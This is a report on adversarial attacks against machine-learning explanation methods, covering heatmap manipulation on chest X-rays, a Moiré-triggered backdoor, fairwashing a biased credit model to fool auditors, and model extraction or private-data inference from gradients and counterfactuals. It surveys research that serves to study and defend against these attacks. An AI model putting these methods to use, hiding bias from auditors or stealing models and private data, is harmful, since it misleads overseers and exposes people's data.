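# Adversarial attacks on AI explanations: what has been tested on images, tables, text, graphs, time series and reinforcement learning agents

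## What it means to attack an explanation

Neural networks and other machine-learning models return an output, such as a diagnosis or a credit decision, without giving reasons for it. An explanation method, or explainer, is a procedure that explains the output afterwards, most often by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. Developers use these explanations to debug models, auditors to look for bias, and doctors to judge whether a diagnosis rests on the right part of a scan. An adversarial attack on an explanation is a deliberate change to the input, the data, the model or the explainer that makes the explanation misleading. The field grew out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a model misclassify them. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek,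 2023) traces the first attack on explanations to *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017).

*Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, by Zhang, Chao and colleagues, gives an example using a chest X-ray. A neural network put the probability of atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, at 58.1%, and heatmaps marked the regions of the image that contributed to that figure. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to alter the pixels very slightly, aiming to keep the prediction where it was while moving the heatmap to a square in the top right corner of the image. The prediction held, but the heatmaps from all seven explainers they tried moved towards the corner.

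They also ran the attack in reverse. On an X-ray that showed atelectasis, small pixel changes cut the predicted probability of the disease from 67.1% to 2% but left the heatmaps much the same, so a doctor checking them would find nothing wrong.

### The model, the input and the explainer

In this section, f is the model, x is the input and f(x) is the prediction. The input could be the pixel values of an X-ray, for example, or a table row representing a loan application. The explainer is a function g that takes both the model and the input, so the explanation is g(f, x). When g returns one score per input feature, the explanation is called a feature attribution. A heatmap is a feature attribution drawn over an image.

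The simplest attribution is the gradient, g(f, x) = ∇f(x), which measures how fast the model's score changes when each feature changes a little. It has a known blind spot. Suppose a score rises one-for-one with a feature until the feature reaches 1, then stays flat. At a value of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the feature produced the whole score. Integrated gradients repair this by starting from a reference input x⁰ (a black image, say), walking to x in M small steps, averaging the gradient along the way, and multiplying by the distance travelled:

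(x − x⁰) × (1/M) × Σₖ ∇f(x⁰ + (k/M)(x − x⁰)), for k = 1 to M.

In the example, with a reference of 0, the average gradient is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets the correct score of 1.

Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network, which produces a stack of coarse maps that each respond to some visual pattern. *On the Effectiveness of Explanation-Aware Adversarial Training* (Hahnemann, Noppel and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as weighting each map by the average gradient flowing back to it, adding the weighted maps together and enlarging the sum to the size of the image. The gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM are all backpropagation-based methods, which pass a signal backwards through the network and so need access to its internals.

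Perturbation-based methods only need to query the model. LIME makes many altered copies of x, collects the model's predictions on them, and fits a simple linear model that gives more weight to the copies closest to x. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. The players are the features, and the payout is the difference between this prediction and the average prediction. A feature's score is the change in the prediction when it joins the others, averaged over every order in which the features could join. SHAP fills in the features that have not yet joined with values from a background dataset, which an attacker can also tamper with.

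Explanations can also take forms other than a set of scores. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have produced a different outcome. *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (Vadillo, Santana and Lozano, 2021) gives the example of a rejected loan request that would succeed if the applicant had a higher income. Concept-based explanations relate a prediction to an idea that people recognise, for example by measuring how strongly the label "zebra" depends on stripes. Global explanations describe the model's behaviour over a whole dataset X, so the notation becomes g(f, X). A common example is the partial dependence plot. It is made by setting one feature, such as age, to the same value in every row, averaging the predictions, and repeating this for other values to draw a curve.

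### Where an attacker can intervene

An explanation depends on f, x and g, and sometimes on a dataset, so an attacker can interfere with it in several places. Baniecki and Biecek describe ten kinds of attack in a shared notation, and these reduce to five points of entry.

| What the attacker changes | In symbols | Effect on the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The input | x → x' | g(f, x') ≠ g(f, x) |
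| The training data | X → X', and so f → f' | g(f', x) ≠ g(f, x) |
| The data used to compute the explanation | X → X', with f unchanged | g(f, X') ≠ g(f, X) |
| The model | f → f' | g(f', x) ≠ g(f, x), while f'(x) ≈ f(x) on real data |
| The explainer | g → g' | g'(f, x) ≠ g(f, x) |

Real attacks often combine these. In *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, Fang and Choromanska (2022) trained a chest X-ray network on ordinary images and on copies overlaid with a Moiré pattern, the wavy interference that appears when someone photographs a screen. On clean images the network produced sensible heatmaps and would pass a normal validation test. When the pattern was present, the heatmap shifted to the edge of the image. The attacker controls the training data and objective, and later needs the pattern to appear in an input. Fang and Choromanska have in mind a user who downloads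 a ready-made model from an untrusted source.

Changing the data behind the explanation takes less skill. A bank under audit can distort a partial dependence plot without touching the model by choosing which customers go into the sample. Changing the explainer is the most brazen option. *SoK*, Noppel and Wressnegger's survey of attacks and defences, describes a version in which the operator of a biased model trains a set of unbiased stand-ins. The biased model still makes each decision, but the operator reports the explanation from the stand-in whose prediction is closest.

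*A View on Vulnerabilites*, by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, also covers the use of genuine explanations to steal models or private data. This is a different problem because the explanation can be accurate.

### What moves and what stays put

For changes to the input, two sets of conditions define the main attacks. Both limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget ε. An explanation-only attack finds an x' such that

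‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') ≈ f(x), g(f, x') ≠ g(f, x).

An explanation-preserving attack reverses the last two conditions:

‖x' − x‖ ≤ ε, f(x') ≠ f(x), g(f, x') ≈ g(f, x).

The X-ray with the heatmap in the corner is an example of an explanation-only attack, and the X-ray whose probability fell to 2% is an example of an explanation-preserving one. An attacker can also change the prediction and steer the explanation towards a chosen picture, perhaps one that makes the false prediction look well founded. Noppel and Wressnegger call this a dual attack, but it has the same purpose as an explanation-preserving attack, which is to get a wrong output past a reviewer. Terminology varies between papers. Hahnemann and colleagues use "explanation-only" just for attacks that ignore the prediction altogether, and use "prediction-preserving" for what this report calls explanation-only.

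To find x', Ghorbani and colleagues first choose a measure D of how much the new explanation differs from the original. At each step, they compute which direction of pixel change increases D fastest, move the image slightly in that direction, and clip the result so that no pixel differs from its original value by more than ε. After 300 steps, they keep the image with the largest D among those that still receive the original label. Depending on D, the attack lowers the scores of the most important pixels, moves the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, or concentrates importance in a region chosen in advance.

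An explanation-only attack could cause harm even when the prediction is correct. Pachl and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which an attacker shifts the highlighted region on a CT scan, so the cancer diagnosis stands but the radiologist takes the biopsy from the wrong place. The motive for explanation-preserving attacks is plainer. Vadillo and colleagues point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example assumes a person who sees only the input. Someone who also sees the output may notice that it is wrong and overrule it, unless it comes with a plausible explanation.

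### Unfaithful, unstable or manipulated

An explanation can mislead without being attacked if it is unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect what determined the output. One way to check a heatmap is to replace the network's learned weights with random numbers. The heatmap should change if it depends on what the network learned. Baniecki and Biecek credit such randomisation tests, by Adebayo and colleagues, with showing that judging explanations by eye can favour methods that merely look convincing.

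Instability under random noise is another defect. Ghorbani and colleagues randomly raised or lowered every pixel of ImageNet photographs by 8 units. On average, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000 afterwards, yet the overall shape of the heatmaps hardly changed. Researchers who reported only the overlap after an optimised attack could therefore present 30% as a success for the attack, even though random noise would have reduced the overlap just as much.

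Manipulation means that someone chose the change and got an effect that chance would not have produced, so an attack has to be compared with accidental changes. *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, by Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, allows this comparison for heatmaps of skin lesions. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), on which 1 means identical. For Grad-CAM++, a later variant of Grad-CAM, on a ResNet50 network, similarity to the original heatmap was 0.95 after a loss of image contrast and 0.53 after an explanation-only attack, which looks like manipulation. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, similarity was 0.62 in both cases. The attack seems to have achieved no more there than an accidental loss of contrast would, and some of the drop may come from SmoothGrad's own random sampling. The comparison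 is rough, since the researchers did not match the size of the contrast change to the attack's budget and attacked only 100 images per method.

None of these defects implies the others. An explainer that returned the same picture for every input would be stable, impossible to attack through the input, and useless. Conversely, Ghorbani and colleagues argue that their attack does not show that the gradient is wrong. The gradient correctly reports the network's local sensitivity at both x and x', and the sensitivity is very different at the two points. They therefore attribute the fragility to the network. That is a fair point about the method, but it is little help to someone reading the heatmaps, who cannot see that x' differs from x.

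Published work does not always distinguish the categories. Zhang and colleagues define robustness as consistency when an image is "randomly transformed", but test it with an optimised change aimed at a chosen corner, so they measured manipulation.

### What an experiment has to report

To show that an attacker can steer an explanation, a study needs a threat model, an attack budget, a check on the prediction, a measure of distance between explanations, and a comparison with random noise.

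The threat model states what the attacker knows and can change. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and knows the explainer, while a black-box attacker can only send queries. Pachl and colleagues found that most published attacks are white-box. Some, such as *eXIAA* (2025), are black-box. Attacks can be much weaker without white-box access. With full access to their own networks, Zhang and colleagues pushed the AUC (a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) from 0.88 to 0.05 or lower while the heatmaps stayed similar. They also attacked a commercial prototype whose internals they could not see, using images they had altered with stand-in models, and the AUC dropped by 8.6%.

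A result means little unless the attack limits how much the input can change, because any explanation will change if the input changes enough. For images, the usual limit is a maximum change per pixel. Repetto and colleagues allowed 2 out of 255 by default, and Hahnemann and colleagues allowed 8. Other kinds of data need other units, such as the number of edges changed in a graph. The number of steps the attack runs for also matters. Hahnemann and colleagues found that their attacks fooled the prediction early on but needed at least 200 steps before the explanation stopped getting closer to its target. A defence may therefore withstand a 20-step attack only because the attack stopped too early.

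An explanation-only attack must at least keep the model's predicted label the same. If the label flips from dog to cat, Noppel and Wressnegger argue, the explanation ought to change, because it now concerns a different question. Keeping the label is still a weak condition, since the model's confidence could fall sharply without the label changing. For attacks that replace the model, they distinguish equal accuracy from high agreement. A new model with equal accuracy can make different mistakes from the old one, whereas high agreement requires the two to give the same answers, including the wrong ones.

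Different measures of the distance between explanations can give conflicting results. Repetto and colleagues attacked plain gradient heatmaps of pneumonia X-rays on a ResNet50, and the structural similarity (SSIM) fell to 0.31, which suggests that the explanation was badly damaged. Their own measure, which compares neighbourhoods of pixels rather than single pixels, gave 0.76 out of 1 for the same heatmaps. It helps to relate such scores to what people see. Hahnemann and colleagues asked seven annotators to judge whether manipulated heatmaps were close to the attacker's target, and used the answers to set their threshold for success.

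The random-noise comparison should use the same budget as the attack. Ghorbani and colleagues include a noise comparison, and *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) compares its attack with random and Gaussian perturbations. The main text of the chest X-ray study has neither a noise comparison nor a stated pixel limit. Its explanation-only result is still persuasive, because random noise is very unlikely to move heatmaps from seven explainers to a corner chosen in advance. But when an attack aims only to make the explanation different, we can't tell how much of the change it caused without a noise comparison.

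## What the surveys count, by data type and explanation method

Most published attacks on explanations target models that take images or tables. Two surveys list enough papers to measure this imbalance. Baniecki and Biecek tabulated 25 works on attacks. Pachl and colleagues reviewed more than 70 publications up to March 2024, including many that use explanations to attack something other than the explanations themselves.

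Neither survey was a systematic review. Baniecki and Biecek started from prominent papers published since 2019, when Ghorbani and colleagues' attack on heatmaps appeared at a conference, in two journals and at four machine-learning conferences (ICML, ICLR, NeurIPS and AAAI). They then searched those papers' citation networks, leaving out work that evaluates explanations without considering an attacker. Pachl and colleagues took papers from three earlier surveys, including Baniecki and Biecek's, and added others from leading conferences, journals and citation networks. Because the second tally draws partly on the first, agreement between them is only weak confirmation of either.

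### The tallies

| Data or model | Baniecki and Biecek: attacks | Baniecki and Biecek: defences | Pachl and colleagues: attacks on explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 14 | 12 | 22 |
| Tables | 13 | 9 | 12 |
| Text | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Graphs | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Audio and other time series | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision-language models | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning agents | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate works | 25 | 21 | 37 |

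Some works use two types of data, so the columns add up to more than the totals. Of the 25 attacks in the first column, 11 use only images, 10 use only tables, three use both and one uses text.

Two of those 25 works, one by Shokri and colleagues and one by Pawelczyk and colleagues, use explanations to work out whose records a model was trained on, rather than falsifying the explanations. Without them, the list has 23 works, 13 with images and 11 with tabular data. The table includes no works on reinforcement learning, but in their closing discussion Baniecki and Biecek mention an attack by Huai and colleagues on the explanations of reinforcement learning agents, and say that no directly related work had followed it. They list one attack on a graph network in a separate table, but it targets fairness measures rather than explanations.

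Most of the image studies use ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In Baniecki and Biecek's final table, nine works use it, out of 11 that use only images and 14 that use images at all. Their text instead gives 8 out of 11 image studies. That figure fits the 23-work table in an earlier workshop version of the survey, without the paper by Shokri and colleagues, so they probably carried it over from there. They describe the tabular experiments as more varied. These include data on heart disease, apartment prices and Android malware, but eight of the 13 tabular works use at least one of three sources: credit records, the COMPAS data on reoffending, and the Adult census data on income.

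Pachl and colleagues put text and numerical data in one category, so the split in the last column is based on the papers' titles. Three of the 15 works in that category attack explanations of text classifiers. Judging by its title, the single graph paper, by Li and colleagues, is about whether explainers for graph networks are robust to noise rather than to an attacker.

### Which explanation methods researchers have attacked

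Of the 22 image works in the tables by Pachl and colleagues, 21 target a backpropagation-based method, and only two of those also test a perturbation-based method. The remaining work, by Brown and Kvinge, attacks concept-based explanations.

Tabular work covers more than LIME and SHAP, although it is often summed up that way. Of the 13 tabular works that Baniecki and Biecek list, six cover SHAP, LIME or partial dependence plots and five cover backpropagation-based methods, with two works in both groups. Two more concern counterfactual explanations, one concerns sets of rules that summarise a model, and one uses the researchers' own explainer. Of the two counterfactual papers, the one by Slack and colleagues manipulates the explanation, while the one by Pawelczyk and colleagues presents a privacy attack.

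Pachl and colleagues write that most of the attacks they found concern perturbation- and permutation-based methods, but their tables list 28 works that attack backpropagation-based explanations and only 13 that attack perturbation-based ones. Attackers can exploit mathematical weaknesses in both families, but popularity also influences which methods they target. Baniecki and Biecek observe that attackers mostly pick the oldest and most popular explainers, such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. The methods the two researchers recommend testing next include TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, and ProtoPNet, an image network designed to be interpretable from the start.

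### Attacks that use explanations as a tool

An attacker who wants to change a model's prediction can use an accurate explanation to find the pixels or words that matter most and alter only those. This makes it faster to find a change that works, and the change is smaller. Pachl and colleagues cite 16 works on this kind of attack: ten on images, three on graphs, two on text and one on tables.

Other attackers want the model or the data behind it. *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) divides these attacks into model extraction (building a copy of the model), membership inference (determining whether a record was in the training set), and model inversion (reconstructing private inputs).

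Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, worked out how much a gradient gives away. For a linear model, f(x) = w·x, the gradient is the weight vector w itself, so one query reveals the whole model. For a network with one hidden layer of h units,

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0), for i = 1 to h,

the gradient at x is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the units that are switched on at that point. The attacker moves along a random line through the input space. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches on or off, and then it jumps by wᵢAᵢ or −wᵢAᵢ. A binary search locates each jump. After h searches the attacker knows every unit's weights apart from their signs, and a set of linear equations supplies those. Provided the vectors Aᵢ are linearly independent, the number of queries grows roughly as h log h, however many features the input has. With predictions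 alone, an attacker would need on the order of d × h queries for an input with d features.

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues trained a copy to match both the predictions and the gradients of the original. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their copy of a small convolutional network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only predictions. The reduction was only about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two larger networks trained on small colour photographs. Counting queries also overstates the advantage of gradients, since a single gradient for an MNIST image contains 784 numbers, one for each pixel. SmoothGrad explanations, which smooth the gradients, were about as useful to the attacker as raw gradients.

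Each counterfactual explanation shows the attacker a point just across the model's decision boundary, which helps the attacker copy the model. *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reports that Aïvodji and colleagues used 1,000 counterfactual queries to build a copy that agreed with an income model on about 93% of cases. Khouna and colleagues recovered exact equivalents of decision trees and random forests.

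Membership inference works because models often treat their training records differently from new ones. Shokri and colleagues used the variance of the scores in an explanation, which tends to be lower for records the model has seen. Pawelczyk and colleagues used the distance from a person's record to the counterfactual the system offers them. In one setting with credit data, their attack identified 5.13% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others, about five times better than guessing. In several settings with income and diabetes data, it did little better than chance.

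For model inversion, the clearest case is a linear model explained with exact Shapley values. There a feature's score is its weight multiplied by the distance of the feature from its average:

φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), and so xᵢ = x̄ᵢ + φᵢ/wᵢ.

Anyone who knows the weights and averages can calculate a person's private data from that person's explanation. For other models, an attacker has to learn the relationship approximately. Luo and colleagues did this by submitting their own inputs to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. They could then estimate another customer's features from that customer's explanation. The attack also works on records that were not in the training data, so protecting that data does not stop it.

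Oksuz and colleagues compiled 25 studies of extraction, membership inference and inversion, with literature checked up to August 2026. Fourteen use tables, 11 use images (one uses both) and one uses graphs. None uses text. One of the tabular studies also uses EEG recordings. Counterfactuals are the most common explanation method, appearing in eight studies, though attackers have rarely tried to falsify them. SHAP or other Shapley-based scores and raw gradients appear in six each.

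Not all of the reported success is due to explanations. Oksuz and colleagues argue that the relevant quantity is the difference an explanation makes to an otherwise identical attacker:

Δ = M(with the explanation) − M(without it),

where M is the attack's success, and the attacker's other knowledge and number of queries stay fixed. Many studies change the attack algorithm at the same time as they add the explanation, which makes Δ impossible to isolate. The EEG study, by Ezzeddine and colleagues, does report both figures: accuracy in identifying training records rose from 58% to 77% when the attacker also received counterfactuals.

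### Why images and tables dominate

Researchers who attack explanation methods will tend to work on the data types those methods were built for. *eXIAA*, which describes an attack on image explanations, says it uses images because computer vision motivated most explanation methods. Baniecki and Biecek observe that research on explainable AI in general concentrates on images and tables.

There is also a technical reason why some privacy attacks favour tables. Oksuz and colleagues' own extraction method, AUTOLYCUS, uses LIME and SHAP to decide which features to vary in the next query. They report that it worked on several tabular datasets but not on images, where a single pixel's score gives the attacker too little information.

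Shared datasets may have influenced these counts, but none of the surveys tested this. ImageNet comes with many pretrained networks, and researchers who use it can compare a new attack directly with older ones. That would make image experiments easier to run and publish.

Researchers may also prefer data with a ready measure of a small change. The usual limit on changes to each pixel keeps an altered photograph looking the same, whereas replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and removing one bond makes a different molecule. The kinds of attack in the surveys fit this idea. In the tables by Pachl and colleagues, 16 of the 22 image works alter the input. Baniecki and Biecek list 11 tabular works that attack explanations. Only one, by Kuppa and Le-Khac, is labelled "adversarial example", and the others mostly change the model or the data.

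Another explanation for that pattern is that tabular studies often involve a hypothetical company that wants to hide a biased model from an auditor. Because the company owns the model, it doesn't need to disguise small changes to an applicant's record.

Two other facts suggest that the lack of a ready measure is not the main cause of the skew. Sound recordings are continuous signals, so an attacker can limit the change to each sample much as to each pixel in an image, yet the surveys found only one audio paper. Attacks that steal models or training data do not need to keep an input looking the same, but Oksuz and colleagues found none on text. The early adoption of explainers for images and tables, and the shared datasets that came with it, explain both facts better.

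### How far the counts can be trusted

Both surveys missed some attacks. Pachl and colleagues list three attacks on text explanations and Baniecki and Biecek list one. The two additional papers, by Ivankay and colleagues and by Ali and colleagues, date from 2022, before Baniecki and Biecek finished their survey, so the higher count is not evidence of growth. The paper by Ivankay and colleagues appeared at ICLR, one of the conferences Baniecki and Biecek had searched. Pachl and colleagues drew on Baniecki and Biecek's survey but have no entry for the reinforcement learning attack mentioned in it. Neither table includes Fang and Choromanska's 2022 backdoor attack on chest X-ray heatmaps.

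Some entries are misclassified. Pachl and colleagues list *Fairwashing*, by Aïvodji and colleagues, among attacks on backpropagation-based explanations of image models, but Baniecki and Biecek record it as an attack on a fairness measure, tested on random forests with the COMPAS and Adult tabular datasets. Errors like this could change a total by one or two, which hardly matters for the 22 image works but could double a count of one or reduce it to zero.

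The cut-off dates matter more, because both tallies omit every attack on explanations published after March 2024, including the dual-target attack on time series classifiers (2026). *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) presents an attack on the explanations of vision-language models such as CLIP, which have no entry in either survey, and describes the security of these explanations as largely underexplored.

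More recent reviews do not provide a full update. Oksuz and colleagues have the latest cut-off, but they deliberately exclude attacks that only manipulate an explanation. Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara (2025), in *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also concentrate on privacy. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists ten works under resistance to adversarial inputs. They mainly cover feature attributions, and the newest is from 2023. Two are from 2018, before Baniecki and Biecek's search begins, and do not appear in that survey's tables.

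Even a complete count would measure where researchers have looked, not where explanations are safe. An empty cell can mean that nobody has tried an attack, or that someone tried, failed and never published. *eXIAA* predicts that its method could extend to time series, text and tables, and *Unifying VXAI* predicts that tests for feature attributions would carry over easily to other kinds of explanation. Counts can also overstate the evidence in a cell, since nine studies that all use ImageNet provide less independent evidence than nine studies on different data.

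Published negative results need the same caution, because they apply only to the attack tested. Pachl and colleagues report that Shokri and colleagues found a significant risk of membership inference from backpropagation-based explanations on tables but not on images, and conjectured that perturbation-based explanations were not vulnerable. In 2024 Liu and colleagues tried a different attack on a network trained on small photographs. They used the explanation to choose which parts of a photograph to disturb, then measured how quickly the model's confidence fell. According to Oksuz and colleagues, this attack separated training images from others with an AUC of about 0.92 to 0.93 for all seven explainers, including LIME and SHAP. A version that disturbed the images without using an explanation also improved substantially on older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

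## Theory: why gradient and perturbation explanations can be manipulated

A function with two input features is enough to show how a gradient explanation can change while the output barely moves:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂).

Nearly all of the output comes from x₁, because the sine term never adds or subtracts more than 0.01. But the sine term oscillates very quickly, so its slope can be steep. The gradient is (1, 10 cos(1000x₂)). At x₂ = 0 this equals (1, 10), so a gradient explanation rates x₂ as ten times as important as x₁. Moving x₂ by about 0.0016 reaches the sine term's peak, where the gradient is (1, 0), so x₁ becomes the top feature and x₂ appears irrelevant. This raises the output by only 0.01, which an attacker could cancel by lowering x₁ by 0.01.

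### Curvature limits how far an explanation can move

The gradient swings round so quickly because the function has large second derivatives. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, traced the fragility of neural network explanations to this property. The simplest form of their argument appears in a follow-up, *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020). Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of f, and suppose that its size never exceeds some number H*. Then for any path of length ℓ from x to x',

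‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x')‖ ≤ H* × ℓ.

In the example, H* is 10,000 and the path is 0.00157 long, so the gradient can change by at most 15.7. It actually changes by 10.

The 2019 version is more geometric. It considers the set S of all inputs that give exactly the same output as x. With two features, S is a curve like a contour line on a map, and the gradient always points at right angles to it. If the gradient turns sharply as the attacker moves along the contour, the contour must bend sharply too. Writing n(x) for the gradient scaled to length 1, the theorem is

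‖n(x) − n(x')‖ ≤ |λmax| × d(x, x') ≤ βC × d(x, x').

Here λmax is the greatest curvature of S near x, and d(x, x') is the length of the shortest path within S between the two points. The number β measures how abruptly the network's units switch on, and C depends on the weights.

The theorem assumes that the network's units are smooth, that the output stays exactly constant, that the part of S near x is in one piece, and that the gradient's length never falls below some positive number c. Calculating C involves dividing by c, so the guarantee becomes weak where the function is nearly flat. C also contains products of the weights' sizes in every layer, which can grow very quickly with depth.

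The bound is loose in the example when x₁ is lowered to keep the output constant. The sharpest bend is 10,000 and the distance along the contour is 0.0102, so the bound on the difference between the two arrows is 102. Two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2, and these differ by 1.34.

The theorem also works in only one direction. Low curvature guarantees that the explanation cannot move far, but high curvature merely permits it to. To show that explanations really do move, Dombrowski and colleagues needed an attack. They chose a target explanation t and looked for an altered image x' that minimised

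‖g(f, x') − t‖² + γ‖f(x') − f(x)‖².

The first term of the loss makes the explanation resemble the target, the second keeps the output close to the original, and γ sets the balance between them. The experiment used a pretrained VGG-16 image network and 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs for each of six explainers. The attack altered one photograph in each pair over 500 to 1,500 steps so that its heatmap would match the other's. In one case, it gave a photograph of a dog the heatmap of a cat. Every image kept its original label, and the median change in the network's outputs was around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results on three other network designs.

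All six explainers used backpropagation, but the theorem covers only the gradient. Dombrowski and colleagues expected similar results to hold for the others and left the proof to later work.

### Why the attack needs a substitute for ReLU

The networks in these experiments are built from ReLU units, which return their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU network's output is therefore made of flat facets, like a cut gemstone, and its slope jumps at the edges. Milli and colleagues used these jumps to copy models. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the prediction as piecewise linear but the attribution as piecewise constant.

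This makes the explanation fragile, since a tiny step across an edge can change it. It also makes the attack harder to carry out. Within a facet, small changes to the image don't affect the gradient, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, and gradient descent can't be used to find changes that bring the explanation closer to the target.

Dombrowski and colleagues solved this by replacing ReLU with softplus during the attack:

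softplus(z) = (1/β) log(1 + exp(βz)).

Softplus looks like ReLU with a rounded corner, and a larger β makes the corner sharper. At β = 100 the two functions differ by at most 0.007, but softplus has a usable second derivative, with a maximum of β/4. For all but one of the explainers, the researchers raised β from 10 to 100 during the attack. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network, and the manipulated explanation remained.

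Replacing ReLU with softplus is more useful for the attack than for the theorem. As β grows and softplus approaches ReLU, the bound βC grows without limit, so it gives no guarantee for the networks that people actually use. The 2020 paper extends the argument to ReLU and obtains a bound that depends only on the weights. But a ReLU network's gradient can jump at the edge of a linear region, so no bound for such a network can shrink to zero as the attacker's step does.

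### Smoothing as a defence

If the kinks in ReLU make an explanation easy to manipulate, smoothing them should help. Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus, with β around 1, only when computing the explanation, and left the predicting network unchanged. On manipulated images, this restored a heatmap close to the original. When they attacked the smoothed explanations directly, the resulting heatmaps resembled the target less than those from attacks on the unsmoothed explanations, even though the changes to the images were as large or larger.

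SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it averages over noisy copies of the input, so it took 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. The researchers proved a link between the two methods only for a one-layer network.

In the two-feature example, SmoothGrad averages the gradient over random noise with standard deviation σ, which multiplies the slope of the ripple by exp(−(1000σ)²/2). With σ = 0.001, the score of x₂ at the starting point falls from 10 to 6.1, so x₂ still ranks first and the attack still works. With σ = 0.003, the score falls to 0.11, and x₁ ranks first both before and after the attacker's move. To stop the attack, the noise has to be wide compared with the ripples, and a defender may not know how wide the ripples are.

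Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020) proved a general version in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*. If the model's output never exceeds F in absolute value, a SmoothGrad explanation changes by at most 2F/σ² per unit of distance the input moves. The bound doesn't require the network to be smooth, so it also applies to ReLU networks. *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024) gives a related guarantee for explanations averaged over a ball of nearby inputs. The cosine similarity between the explanations of x and x' stays above a minimum that depends on how much the balls around the two inputs overlap. For a given shift, that overlap shrinks as the number of features grows.

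Developers can also train the network itself to be less curved. The 2020 paper does this in three ways: penalising large weights, training with softplus, and penalising the Hessian directly. Computing the exact Hessian requires one backward pass per pixel, so the researchers estimate the Hessian's size from random vectors. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) computes it exactly, but only for three tabular datasets.

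The 2020 experiments provide weaker evidence than the theory might suggest. The main tests added Gaussian noise to small photographs and measured how much the explanations changed. The paper calls these inputs "adversarially perturbed", but nobody optimised the noise, so the tests measured instability rather than resistance to an attacker.

Smoothing may also make the gradient a less faithful explanation of the prediction, because a network with softplus at β = 1 is a different function from the ReLU network that made the prediction. In the 2019 experiments, gradient heatmaps at low β looked more like those of guided backpropagation, which Sarpong and Commey list as failing randomisation tests, though this resemblance does not prove that smoothed gradients would fail them too.

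Very smooth units may also make predictions easier to attack. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) found that networks trained to resist attacks on their predictions did best when the largest second derivative of their units was between 4 and 10. For softplus, this means a β of 16 to 40. A network trained at β = 1 to protect its explanations would be far below that range. Smoothing only the explanation avoids this problem.

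### Same predictions on real data, different gradients

An attacker who controls the model has much more freedom. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that discriminates against women. The bank's model scores applicants as 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women, and income is scaled to between 0 and 1. The gradient is (0.9, 0.1), which reveals the discrimination.

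The bank now adds a third feature, the tax each applicant has paid. Everyone pays 40%, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the explanation now suggests that the decision was based mainly on income and taxes.

This works because real applicants occupy only part of the space of possible inputs, a flat surface where taxes equal 40% of income, and the bank has changed the model's behavior only for inputs off that surface. Realistic images also occupy only part of their input space. A 28 × 28 picture has 784 pixels, but pictures of clothes vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. The set of realistic inputs is called the data manifold. Training determines how a model behaves along the manifold but barely constrains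 its slope in other directions.

Anders and colleagues proved this formally. Suppose the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface inside a D-dimensional input space, and all explanation scores are scaled to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Then for any model f and any target explanation t, there is another model f' that has exactly the same outputs as f everywhere on the surface and whose gradient explanation has a mean squared error of at most d/D from t.

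The proof starts by choosing coordinates so that the first d run along the surface and the others, which are zero on the surface, lead away from it. Near any point the new model can be

f'(x) = f(x₁, …, x_d) + Σᵢ tᵢxᵢ, for i = d + 1 to D.

The added terms are zero on the surface, so the predictions there stay the same. But the slope in each outward direction is now tᵢ, the value the attacker wants. The attacker controls all but d of the D scores, and each of those d scores adds at most 1/D to the mean squared error. For a curved surface, the rest of the proof joins such local pieces together smoothly.

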